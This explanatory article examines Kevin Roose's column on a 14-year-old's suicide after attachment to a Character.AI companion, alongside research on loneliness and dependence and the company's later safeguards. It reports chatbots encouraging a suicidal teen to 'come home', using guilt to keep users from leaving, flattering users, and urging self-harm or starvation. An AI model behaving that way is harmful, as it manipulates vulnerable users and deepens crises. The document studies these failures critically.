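# Kevin Roose's "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?" and the harms of companion chatbots

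## What Roose reported, and how

*Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024), by Kevin Roose, is a newspaper column about the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who had become attached to a chatbot on the app Character.AI. It appeared on 23 October 2024 in "The Shift", Roose's technology column in The New York Times, as the boy's mother, Megan Garcia, was taking the company to court. In copies of the first version still in circulation, her name appears as Maria in the text and Meghan in a caption. It is correct in a later version, The New York Times' *Can a Chatbot Named Daenerys Targaryen Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide*. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle her lawsuit before it reached a jury, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Anyone in the United States having thoughts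 of suicide can call or text the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline at 988.

### The app and the company

A language model is a program trained on text that writes replies by repeatedly predicting the next word. Character.AI uses one to write the replies of a huge number of personas, which it calls Characters. Users usually create these personas by giving each a name and instructions for how to behave. Many Characters serve as companion chatbots, which people build or use for friendship, romance or emotional support rather than for tasks. In an interview for Fortune, Robbie Torney of the children's media group Common Sense Media contrasted companion chatbots with a bank's help-desk bot, which handles requests and doesn't try to simulate a relationship (Greenfield, 2024, *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old’s suicide, mom’s lawsuit alleges*).

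Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 after leaving Google, where Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The two had led Google's work on a chatbot called Meena, which management declined to release, partly because of concerns about suicide. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), which ran in The New York Times Magazine a year after Roose's column, cites former Google employees who said the team could get good answers when a user spoke of suicide outright, but that people in despair often speak indirectly, which was much harder to handle. The article also reports that Meena's head of safety, Romal Thoppilan, wrote a memo on how the model should deal with such cases, then left with the founders to join Character.AI.

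By October 2024 the service had more than 20 million users, and investors had valued the company at $1 billion. Its terms required users to be at least 13 in the United States and 16 in Europe. The company would not tell Roose how many of its users were under 18, but said the average user spent more than an hour a day on the platform. Roose thought the users seemed very young. One popular Character, a "boy best friend" with a secret crush on the user, had 176 million messages.

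Cai (2024), in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*, reported for Reuters that August that Google would take a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model and that both founders would rejoin Google. Barron puts the price at $2.7 billion. A Google spokesman told Roose that the licence covered only the underlying models and gave Google no access to the chatbots or user data, and that Google had used none of the technology in its products.

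### The case as Roose told it

The Character that Sewell talked to most imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. A user had made the Character without the rights holders' permission. Sewell called it Dany and wrote to it dozens of times a day, sometimes to role-play at length and sometimes just to tell it about his life. Some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. In others, the Character played a friend who listened and always wrote back.

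His family and friends saw him become absorbed in his phone. His grades fell, he got into trouble at school, and he lost interest in Formula 1 and in playing Fortnite with his friends. In his journal he wrote that he liked staying in his room because he could "detach from this 'reality'" and feel closer to Dany. He had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child. After the trouble at school his parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times and also diagnosed him with anxiety and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a childhood condition of persistent irritability and outbursts.

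Sewell preferred to take his problems to Dany, and at one point he told the chatbot that he was having thoughts of suicide. It replied, in Daenerys's voice, that he shouldn't talk like that. In the lines Roose printed, it didn't break character or mention a crisis line. On the night of 28 February 2024, Sewell wrote that he would soon come home to Dany, and the chatbot urged him to. He died that night. He had been able to get to his stepfather's firearm, which was in the house.

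### What the column rests on

Roose lists his sources as what the mother told him, court filings, excerpts from the journal, and chat logs. He also used the company's answers and some tests of his own, and not all of this material is equally strong evidence.

Most of the column's information about home life and medical history comes from Garcia, who was about to become a plaintiff. This includes the statement that her son had no serious behavioural or mental health problems before. Roose discloses that the interview took place during a media tour timed to the filing, and that Garcia pulled printed chat logs out of a folder. This doesn't make her account false, but it means that the person with the most at stake chose what he saw first.

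The draft complaint is even weaker evidence, since a complaint lists what a plaintiff hopes to prove, and Roose uses it mainly to state Garcia's accusations. The filed version is stamped 22 October 2024, the day before the column, although Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two groups representing Garcia, announced that it was filed on Wednesday the 23rd. More importantly, the filed version corrects the column on when Sewell had therapy. Roose put it "earlier this year", in 2024, but Garcia (2024), in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, dates all five sessions to November and December 2023, so they ended about two months before he died.

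The journal and the logs are the best evidence about Sewell himself, because he wrote his part of them at the time and for no audience. But the logs were incomplete, and so is Roose's version of the final exchange. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that she had learned only through the lawsuit that her son made further statements in his last minutes, and that the company would not let her see them, saying they were trade secrets.

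The other flaw is that Character.AI let users overwrite a Character's reply with their own words, after which an "edited" tag appeared beside it. When Roose asked for comment, the company reviewed Sewell's account and said that someone, presumably Sewell, had edited some of the more sexual and graphic replies. Garcia acknowledges the tags in her complaint but says she cannot tell whether the original text was milder or worse. That is a fair point, but it means those messages cannot be used to prove what the model produced. The problem is limited because, according to Roose, most of the messages Sewell received had no edits, and the company's remark concerned the sexual material, not the talk of suicide.

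Roose also tested the app himself. He started the same kinds of conversations on his own account, including some about depression and self-harm, and no crisis pop-up appeared. A crisis pop-up is a message from the app, separate from the Character's reply, that directs the user to a suicide-prevention service. The company had recently begun showing one to some users whose messages contained certain keywords, but it had none running in February, when Sewell died. The tests were informal, since Roose used only one account and didn't report how many times he tried. But they don't rely on claims by the mother, her lawyers or the company, and they show how the app behaved in the autumn of 2024, eight months after the death. In response, the company promised to expand the list of trigger terms for minors and add other safety features.

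Roose states as fact that Sewell knew Dany "wasn't a real person", and points to the notice above every chat that Characters make everything up, but the claim is harder to source than it looks. Garcia gave it some support in an interview that Roose played on his podcast. Greenfield quotes her recollection that when she asked her son who he was talking to, he said it was "just an AI bot", and that she felt relieved. Yet in the complaint, filed the same week, Garcia alleges that he lacked the maturity to understand that the bot was not real. These statements are hard to reconcile. Sewell's journal may explain how both could seem true to her, since Barron later reported that he wrote in it about Daenerys as if she were alive and waiting for him. He could have told his mother that Dany was a bot and still organised his days as if she were real. Roose makes a similar point when he writes that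 Sewell knew, and became attached anyway.

### A question left open

Roose does not answer the question in his headline, whether A.I. can be blamed. He reports that Garcia blames the company, and that the company called the death tragic and said it took safety seriously. He quotes Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher on companion apps, who did not think A.I. companionship was "inherently dangerous" but saw evidence of danger for depressed and chronically lonely users and for people going through change, as teenagers often are. Roose had made A.I. friends for an earlier column and mostly enjoyed it. He writes that claims about how these apps affect mental health are "largely unproven".

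Roose briefly offers two main caveats, that "adolescent mental health problems rarely stem from a single cause" and that Sewell's experience may not be typical of young users. Both are right, but they come well after the opening scene, where the last message and the death are one sentence apart. Readers tend to take that kind of sequence as cause and effect, whatever the writer says later.

Roose is also sceptical of the people who brought him the story. He describes the groups competing to hold A.I. and social media companies to account for harm to children as "a bit of a doom-industrial complex". Some critics, he adds, call the effort a moral panic based on shaky evidence, a cash grab by lawyers, or a simple-minded attempt to blame technology for every teenage problem. Garcia's own team fits Roose's description. The Social Media Victims Law Center had already sued Meta, TikTok and Snap,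 and Tech Justice Law Project called Character.AI "the predator" in its press release. That is a reason to discount the team's adjectives, but not the logs or the missing pop-up, which the company did not dispute even though it had access to the account.

### The last months

Barron had a year longer than Roose to report the story, spent three days with Garcia in Orlando, and read many more of the chats. His account gives more detail about the period that Roose covers in a paragraph.

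Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, just after his 14th birthday. He split his time between his father's house and his mother's, where his stepfather and two small half-brothers also lived, and the adults got on well. At first he tried one Character after another. He told a "therapist" Character that no one loved or liked him. By the summer Daenerys had replaced the others, and he gave up basketball. At the end of August he received his first demerit, for falling asleep in class the day after a very long session on the app. He received two more in September and seven in October. He was paying $9.99 a month for the premium tier with a debit card his parents had given him for vending-machine snacks.

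In September he told a different therapist Character that he might kill himself. This time the reply asked him not to, and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. Sewell answered that it didn't understand. Garcia testified that the chatbot never told her son to talk to a human who could help. That may well be true of Daenerys, but it isn't true of every Character on the app. The difference seems to have depended on the persona and on the words he typed.

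Sewell's parents insisted on access to his phone and checked his social media, where they found nothing alarming. The therapist advised less time on social media and, according to the complaint, did not know he used Character.AI. In February the school put Sewell on behavioural probation, one step short of expulsion. On the 23rd, after he talked back to a teacher and said he was trying to get thrown out, his parents took his phone away and told him he would not get it back until the end of the school year.

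During his five days without the phone, he tried to reach the app on his mother's Kindle and her work computer. He wrote in the journal that he was hurting because he couldn't stop thinking about Dany, and that he would "shift" to Westeros, the world of the series. On Wednesday 28 February he came back from his father's house, searched his mother's home and found the phone. Garcia first heard the name Character.AI from a detective the next day.

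She told Barron that she first thought her son was addicted and that losing his phone had caused withdrawal. She later came to think he was grieving, because she had unknowingly cut him off from someone he believed he loved. Nobody can check this bereaved parent's interpretation, but the journal fits it. The journal also fits what researchers call emotional dependence, relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it displaces other relationships or causes distress when it is unavailable. But in the same week he was also put on probation, argued with a teacher and received a punishment that was to last until May, any of which can weigh heavily on a 14-year-old.

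### First reactions

On the day the column appeared, Common Sense Media (2024) issued a statement in which its chief executive, James Steyer, asked for mental health safeguards and age verification. He urged lawmakers, courts and regulators to hold companies accountable when they fall short, and called the lawsuit a wake-up call for parents as well.

Others thought the blame was misplaced. The comments under Slashdot's *Teen Dies After Intense Bond with Character.AI Chatbot* (2024) are a fair sample of the blunter view. The first blamed depression, the mother's guilt and her alleged wish to get rich, though many replies defended her. The charge about money is the easiest to set aside, since a plaintiff's motives don't change what the logs contain, and Garcia sought changes to the product as well as damages.

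Sewell's parents reportedly had his passcode, limited his screen time, searched his accounts, paid for a therapist and finally took his phone. These facts count against the commenter who wrote "You weren't parenting" of any parent who failed to see such an attachment coming. A narrower criticism is that they could have found the app on his phone, and that his mother stopped worrying when she heard the words "AI bot", but very few parents in 2023 would have done otherwise. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that parents had no clear way to learn that a teenager was using the service unless they noticed the download or the teenager told them, and that the parents of all three teenagers in the first two lawsuits said they had not known.

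Illness is a more serious rival explanation. Max Read, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, pointed out that Sewell was struggling with mood disorders and might have withdrawn without Character.AI. Sewell's early message to the therapist Character about being unloved suggests that he was already somewhat unhappy before he turned mainly to Daenerys. But the new diagnoses came about seven months after he downloaded the app, and Garcia says he had no serious trouble earlier. The order of events can't settle the matter, because depression can lead a boy to a chatbot and a chatbot can also deepen his depression. Illness alone wouldn't clear the company if its product handles people who are ill worst. Ross Douthat, responding to Roose in the Times two days later, thought the trouble reached almost everyone who talks to such bots for long, though he based this on an argument about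 robot stories and offered no data.

Read's first thought on finishing the column was about the gun, which he called an "unquestionably mortally dangerous technology". The objection is sound, since without access to a firearm Sewell might have survived that night even if every chat had been the same. According to Garcia's complaint, police found that the gun was stored lawfully under Florida law, and Sewell came across it while looking for his phone. Access to the gun helps explain why the crisis became fatal, but it doesn't explain how the crisis arose or settle whether anything in the app should have interrupted it.

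The moral-panic objection is strongest against the broader claims people have based on the case. One death cannot show how often companion chatbots do harm, and Roose didn't claim that it could. The objection has less force against the observation that a reporter could talk about self-harm on an app with many teenage users and get no crisis message.

Read stressed that the bot had not talked Sewell into suicide and had at least once tried to talk him out of it. That is a reasonable summary of the explicit exchange about suicide as Roose printed it, but not of the last exchange, in which the bot encouraged Sewell to come home. Garcia also quotes a reply, absent from the column, that appears to dismiss a doubt he had raised about going through with it. Read also asked whether it mattered that the app was A.I., since a boy could just as well lose hours every day to X, Discord or YouTube. He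 was unsure, and noted that some people seem especially prone to obsession with chatbots. The case favours treating chatbots as different in at least one respect, since Sewell had a phone full of other apps but the journal he kept after losing the phone is about Dany.

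## How a companion chatbot creates attachment and misses a crisis

A language model generated both the replies that comforted Sewell for months and the one that urged him to come home on the last night by the same process, continuing a love story one word at a time.

### How the model writes a reply

Before each reply, the app puts together a single text from the Character's description, as much of the earlier conversation as the model can take in, and the user's latest message. The model then gives every possible next word a probability:

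$$P(w_t \mid c,\, h,\, m,\, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the next word of the reply, $c$ the description of the Character, $h$ the conversation so far, $m$ the latest message, and $w_1$ to $w_{t-1}$ the words of the reply so far. The upright bar means "given". The app randomly picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the reply and repeats the calculation until the reply is finished. Real systems use fragments of words, but that makes no difference here. No term in the expression stands for the truth or the user's safety. These can affect the reply only by changing how likely each word is, for instance if the developers trained the model to respond to talk of suicide with concern.

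A working companion chatbot takes very little to build. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, built one for their experiments from a general-purpose OpenAI model. They named it Jessie and gave it a short description of a creative, very talkative personality. They also supplied the last 40 messages of the chat so that Jessie would stay consistent about details it had mentioned, such as having a dog.

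Training also pushes models towards agreeing with users. Developers commonly adjust a model towards the replies people prefer, and people often prefer replies that validate them. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, that this leaves models prone to flattery and unwarranted affirmation. Barron adds that Character.AI's model learned from its users' chats how to be more engaging.

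### Attachment without illusion

Unlike a human friend, Dany was available at any hour and answered Sewell almost at once. Nagata and colleagues point out that confiding in a chatbot also carries none of the social risk of confiding in a person, which may make it especially attractive to young people who are depressed or anxious.

A chatbot that agrees with its user is easier to talk to than most friends, and in the chats Barron read, the Character went along with the roles that Sewell imagined for the two of them. Because $h$ includes what the user wrote earlier, old confidences and pet names reappear in new replies, and a user who leaves loses that shared history. A notice above Sewell's chats said that Characters make everything up, but the notice never changed, while the story below it continued every day with the Character still in its role.

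*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, links attachment with largely the same features, including roleplay and memory, and with harm to users' social lives and schoolwork. People who post about their companions are probably more involved with them than most users are, so the analysis is better evidence of how attachment develops than of how often it does.

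This can happen even when the user knows the bot isn't a person. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had adults chat for 15 minutes with a bot they knew was an AI and then say goodbye. The bot tried to keep many of them from leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back, and found a polite response in 42.8% of them. One participant reassured the bot that it had been "more than enough". These people had no history with the bot and were only being as polite as they would be with anyone. Someone who has confided in a Character for months has a much stronger reason to stay than politeness.

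### Why "suicide" and "come home" got different answers

Barron's account of the chats suggests that the Daenerys Character's response depended on how explicitly Sewell wrote about suicide. It tried to dissuade him when he used explicit words such as "suicide", but encouraged him when he wrote that he would come home to her. A therapist Character also once suggested a hotline in response to explicit words. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) states that the Daenerys Character never de-escalated the situation, but the explicit exchanges Barron quotes contradict this.

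The formula explains the difference. An explicit mention of suicide in $m$ makes words of alarm and pleading likely, because people usually respond that way in the text a model learns from, including fiction. Even then, the Character pleaded as a lover would, telling Sewell what his death would do to her.

According to Barron, Sewell and the Character began using the ordinary phrase "come home" late in 2023 for the day when they would finally be together. By February, $c$ described a queen, $h$ held months of romance, and in $m$ Sewell wrote that the reunion was near, so the most likely continuation was a welcome. Sewell had also spoken of killing himself in his chats with the same Character, and a friend who remembered that would have heard the phrase differently. Either those messages were no longer in the text that the model received, or they influenced its reply less than the story did.

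A keyword filter would not have helped, because it checks each message against a list of terms and would flag "suicide" but not "come home." Adding "come home" to the list would interrupt anyone who was role-playing a soldier's return or chatting on the bus after school, and users would soon learn to dismiss the warning. The bigger problem is that such a filter checks one message at a time, while the danger here lay in how one message related to others written weeks before. Software that assesses the whole conversation could in principle detect that connection, though it would also raise false alarms and miss some real crises.

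Character.AI's founders had encountered this problem at Google with Meena, their earlier chatbot. Barron's anonymous sources said that in 2018 and 2019 early versions answered even blunt requests for dangerous information about suicide. The engineers fixed that, but indirect language remained difficult because a good reply required something like emotional intelligence. One former Google employee remembered suicide as "a big, big, big discussion". These recollections concern Meena, not the model that voiced Daenerys, but they suggest that the kind of failure seen in the last exchange was foreseeable.

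*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews later tests that found the same weakness in many chatbots. In one study, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to prompts that only implied a risk of suicide. In another, researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Newer models handle explicit statements from simulated teenagers much better than older ones did, but still do poorly when warning signs are spread over several messages. Companion chatbots did worse than general assistants in teenage crisis scenarios and referred users to help less often.

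The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, which offers crisis support from people, so they have some stake in the comparison. But they acknowledge that most of the tests used a single message written by a researcher, and that none examined real conversations between young people and chatbots.

### What the research on dependence measured

Bethanie Maples, the Stanford researcher whom Roose quoted, had worked on one of the early studies, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika. The students were lonelier than average and felt the app gave them a lot of support. In their paper on loneliness, De Freitas and colleagues point out that such surveys are limited because lonely people may be more likely to download a companion app in the first place.

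To get round this, they recruited 601 people online and assigned them to spend 15 minutes with an AI chatbot, with a chatbot posing as a human, with a real person, on YouTube, or doing nothing. Among the 54 people in the analysis who talked to the openly artificial chatbot, the average loneliness score fell from 33.5 to 26.8. Among the 46 who talked to a person, it fell from 38.4 to 31.3, and among those who did nothing, it rose. The groups were small because the researchers excluded 305 recruits, most of whom had misread a question about the procedure, but the results held when they included them. In a second experiment, a companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. The participants in the first experiment were 41 on average, and relief after 15 minutes, or even a week, is weak evidence about the effects of ten months of use.

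*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults, with an average age of 39.9, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

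People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence, which is the result most relevant to Sewell's case. This is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month could still have made someone both lonelier and more talkative. People randomly assigned to personal conversations finished slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than those who could talk about anything.

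Participants also used ChatGPT only briefly, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, while Character.AI reported an hour or more for its average user. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot. Those who had were more dependent on ChatGPT by the end of the study, which could mean that companions foster dependence or that dependent people seek them out.

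Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference was still there two weeks after people had gone back to AI. It also led them to see more people in person. This is better causal evidence than the correlation with daily use, but it concerns a different product from companion chatbots, and 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. They seem to have become less lonely partly because they asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. This is compatible with the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured, because a chat may make someone feel better for an evening even if the habit of chatting gives them fewer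 occasions to meet people.

Companion apps can also make it harder to stop chatting. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user on six apps. It chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, for example with guilt or a hint of something left to tell. The figure for Character.AI was 26.5%. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average after a plain goodbye, and for 98 seconds when the bot said it had "one more thing" to say. Curiosity kept them there, and anger made people write more in response to pushier messages, but enjoyment explained neither effect.

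An extra minute and a half falls far short of emotional dependence, and the audit cannot show that anyone designed these replies. A model playing a possessive lover will write clinging goodbyes even if the company never told it to. But the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none in 200 attempts, so companies can evidently avoid them.

### What is known about minors

De Freitas's and Fang's experiments were on adults, and *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a synthesis of research on young people's wellbeing, cautions that findings about dependence in young adults do not automatically apply to adolescents. The evidence on younger users comes mostly from surveys. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the largest recent one, in which Gallup questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third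 had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else had caused both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a generation is giving up people for chatbots.

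Studies that follow the same teenagers over time can at least show what came first, but Nagata and colleagues' review found very few of them. In one, Chinese adolescents with more anxiety and depression were more likely to become dependent on AI later, while dependence did not predict worse mental health. This supports the view that Sewell's illness drove him to the app. But it is a single study of AI use in general, and even if its findings hold for most adolescents, dependence could still badly harm a few. Those few could amount to many teenagers, since the review reports that nearly one in five adolescents turn to consumer AI tools for emotional support or mental health advice.

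None of these studies shows whether companion chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use, but not suicidal thoughts. They cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots may help prevent suicide. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk or whether they sought help.

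Counts of cases cannot show how often chatbots cause harm. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that around 250 people had contacted her organisation about harm they blamed on chatbots, and *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites a review of 36 cases from the media. But according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot in 2025, and in a 2023 survey about one high-school student in five had considered attempting suicide. Many suicidal teenagers would therefore have chatbot conversations on their phones even if the conversations had no effect on them. The cases do show how a chatbot can fail someone, which is a good reason to fix those failures before anyone has worked out how common the harm is.

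### Whether the comfort is itself the hazard

The case for companion chatbots is that they relieve loneliness and give people somewhere to say things that are hard to say to other people. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with greater wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest, although this too is a correlation. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), most of the young companion users in an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, said they found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to certain friends or family members. Sewell told chatbot characters things that his parents and therapist apparently never heard.

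How much confiding helps a suicidal teenager depends on what happens next. A school counsellor can call a parent, whereas Dany could only write another reply. Referring the teenager to a hotline may not be enough either. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, and none of them reported using a crisis line, even though the chatbots had suggested it.

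Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with computers for decades, and Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers on the MIT trial, think the danger begins with the comfort a chatbot provides. In *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, they argue that a chatbot offers "a performance of emotion", that it cannot care about anyone, and that presuming otherwise can be dangerous. They consider guardrails, age limits and better handling of self-harm worth discussing, but also a distraction from the fact that artificial intimacy cannot replace human connection. On this view, Dany would still have been bad for Sewell even if it had recited the hotline number perfectly.

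They are right that the bot did not care about him. It is less clear that performed care is harmful in itself, because the participants who felt less lonely after talking to Jessie knew that Jessie was a chatbot. Pataranutaporn's own trial gives the argument only partial support. Fang and colleagues found that people who thought the chatbot recognised and responded to their feelings socialised more with other people, while those who thought it shared their feelings were more dependent on it. The more expressive voice did not lead to worse results than the neutral one, and among heavy users the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use. The findings about what people believed are exploratory correlations, but they suggest that warmth does less harm than the belief that someone is there to feel it, a belief Sewell expressed when he wrote in his journal that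 Dany loved him and was waiting for him.

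## Safeguards for minors: what Character.AI changed and what laws now require

When Sewell died in February 2024, Character.AI had no crisis pop-up, no parental controls and no features designed for minors. Over the next 21 months, the company added several safeguards and then barred users under 18 from open-ended chat (free back-and-forth conversation with a Character). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a state lawsuit against the company, takes the dates of most of these steps from the company's blog posts.

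### The first notices, October 2024

On 22 October 2024, the date on Garcia's complaint, Character.AI posted a list of changes, including the keyword-triggered crisis pop-up that Roose had failed to set off in his tests. Users would also get a notice after an hour-long session and a revised disclaimer that the AI was not a real person. The company promised to better detect messages that broke its rules and to change its models so that minors would be less likely to see sensitive or suggestive content.

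The pop-up was the only one of these measures aimed directly at suicidal users. It relies on a list of phrases, so it misses indirect language such as "come home". Futurism reporters who tested various Characters built around suicide rarely saw it, even after stating suicidal intent explicitly and urgently. Weeks later they found little improvement.

When a pop-up appears, only the user sees it, and the user can ignore it. In December 2025 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that researchers had clicked past a suicide-help message and carried on chatting. The same broadcast covered Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023 after mentioning her intention 55 times on the app. The app never alerted her parents. The pop-up didn't exist then, and it wouldn't have alerted them if it had.

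The hourly notice tells users how long they have been chatting but doesn't make them stop. The disclaimer addresses confusion about what a Character is, which was probably not Sewell's main difficulty, since his chats already carried one. A Character can also contradict the disclaimer. In an April 2025 risk assessment of the app, Common Sense Media warned that users could become confused about reality and form unhealthy attachments. According to the passages Kentucky quotes, one reason was that Characters sometimes claimed to be real.

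### A separate model for teenagers

By December 2024, Character.AI had built a second language model for users under 18. Its stated aim, Axios reported, was to "guide the model away from certain responses or interactions", especially suggestive ones. According to a copy of the company's guidelines kept by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the teenage version also has more conservative classifiers, programs that sort text into allowed and blocked. The model is less likely to write an unsuitable reply, and the classifiers catch some of those it still writes.

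Teenagers also lost access to most Characters. The company said it would let them use only those its trust and safety team had reviewed, and it stopped them from publishing their own. It kept Characters presented as therapists or doctors, with a stronger warning not to rely on them for professional advice. Sewell had twice told "therapist" Characters how bad he felt.

Tests of teenage accounts found gaps before and after this change. In November 2024, a Futurism reporter registered as a 16-year-old and talked to a pro-anorexia Character that encouraged extreme dieting. A warning appeared only after the harmful exchange and did not end the conversation. Because this test preceded the December announcement, it is mainly evidence of gaps in the October measures. Four months after the announcement, Common Sense Media found that teenagers could still easily reach sexual role-play and dangerous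 advice, particularly in voice calls.

Even a filter that removed every sexual or violent reply would not prevent a teenager from becoming dependent on a Character whose messages are all harmless. Character.AI came close to admitting this in October 2025. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it said it was ending chat for teenagers partly because of questions about how open-ended conversation might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly".

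### What parents could see

At the end of 2024, parents still could not see their child's activity on Character.AI (Gülen, 2024, *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations*). On 25 March 2025, Character.AI introduced Parental Insights, which sends parents a weekly report of the child's average daily time on the app, the Characters the child talks to most and the time spent with each. The report does not include the content of the chats (THE Journal, 2025, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*).

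This safeguard best fits what went wrong in Sewell's family, since neither his parents nor his therapist knew he was using the app. A weekly email listing the hours he spent with "Daenerys" would have given all of them a reason to ask him about it.

But the teenager has to switch on the parental reports and enter a parent's email address, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). A boy who tried to reach the app on his mother's Kindle after losing his phone might not have done that. Futurism found that a child could stop the reports by changing the email address on the account. Opening a second account with a false birthdate also worked. Some experts told Axios that parental controls were a "band-aid on a bullet wound". That seems too harsh for families that don't know the app exists, since a report would at least alert them to it. But parents who already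 know about the app won't learn from the report whether their child has mentioned suicide. Showing them the chats would reveal this, but it would also expose whatever the teenager has confided about them.

### The end of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would limit under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, lower the limit over the following weeks, and end it by 25 November. According to SiliconANGLE, the change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users. Under-18s could still make videos, streams and Stories, in which the user sets up a scene and Characters act it out.

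This change addresses emotional dependence more directly than the others do, because a Story doesn't give the user a companion that answers at any hour. It does less to restrict content, and Kentucky objects that Stories still let minors set up scenes of explicit relationships and violence.

Until late 2025, Character.AI relied on whatever birthdate a user typed. To enforce its ban for minors, the company added age assurance, which means estimating or checking a user's age rather than only asking for it. According to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, an in-house model estimates each user's age from the kinds of Characters they choose, combined with other data from the app or from third parties. Anyone it classes as a minor goes to the teenage version. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a user who disagrees can submit a selfie, and an outside firm, Persona, asks for an identity document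 only if that fails.

At this scale, errors in such a system could affect hundreds of thousands of users. Suppose 2 million of 20 million users are minors, and the model misses one in ten of them. Then 200,000 minors keep open-ended chat. If it also wrongly flags one adult in twenty, 900,000 adults have to prove their age or accept the teenage version. The company could reduce either error by tolerating more of the other. The number of minors is also uncertain, since it presumably comes from the ages users had declared. Persona advises its customers in *Verifying Age* that "no single technology provides perfect accuracy", and recommends starting with easy checks and asking for documents only when necessary.

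On the day of the cut-off, PiunikaWeb reported that the checks were being rolled out gradually and only in the United States, and that users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand saw no change. Australia's eSafety Commissioner tells families that under-18s can no longer use open-ended chat from that date. That is the company's rule, but a determined 15-year-old may still have been able to get around it that week.

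### Kentucky's evidence that the safeguards failed

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its two founders on 8 January 2026. It was the first case by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state mainly claims that the company treated consumers unfairly and misled them about how safe the app was for children. Unlike a bereaved parent, the state can prove that claim without showing that a chatbot caused a particular death. It wants the court to order changes to the product and impose penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation.

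Coleman first filed the complaint with many passages blacked out. On 7 October 2026 he filed an unredacted version and gave it to Reuters. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the conversations, which the state dates to 2025. One Character insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025 a user wrote to the company's help centre that a Character had mocked them as a mentally ill child and urged them to kill themselves. The company replied with an automated message that it would look into the report.

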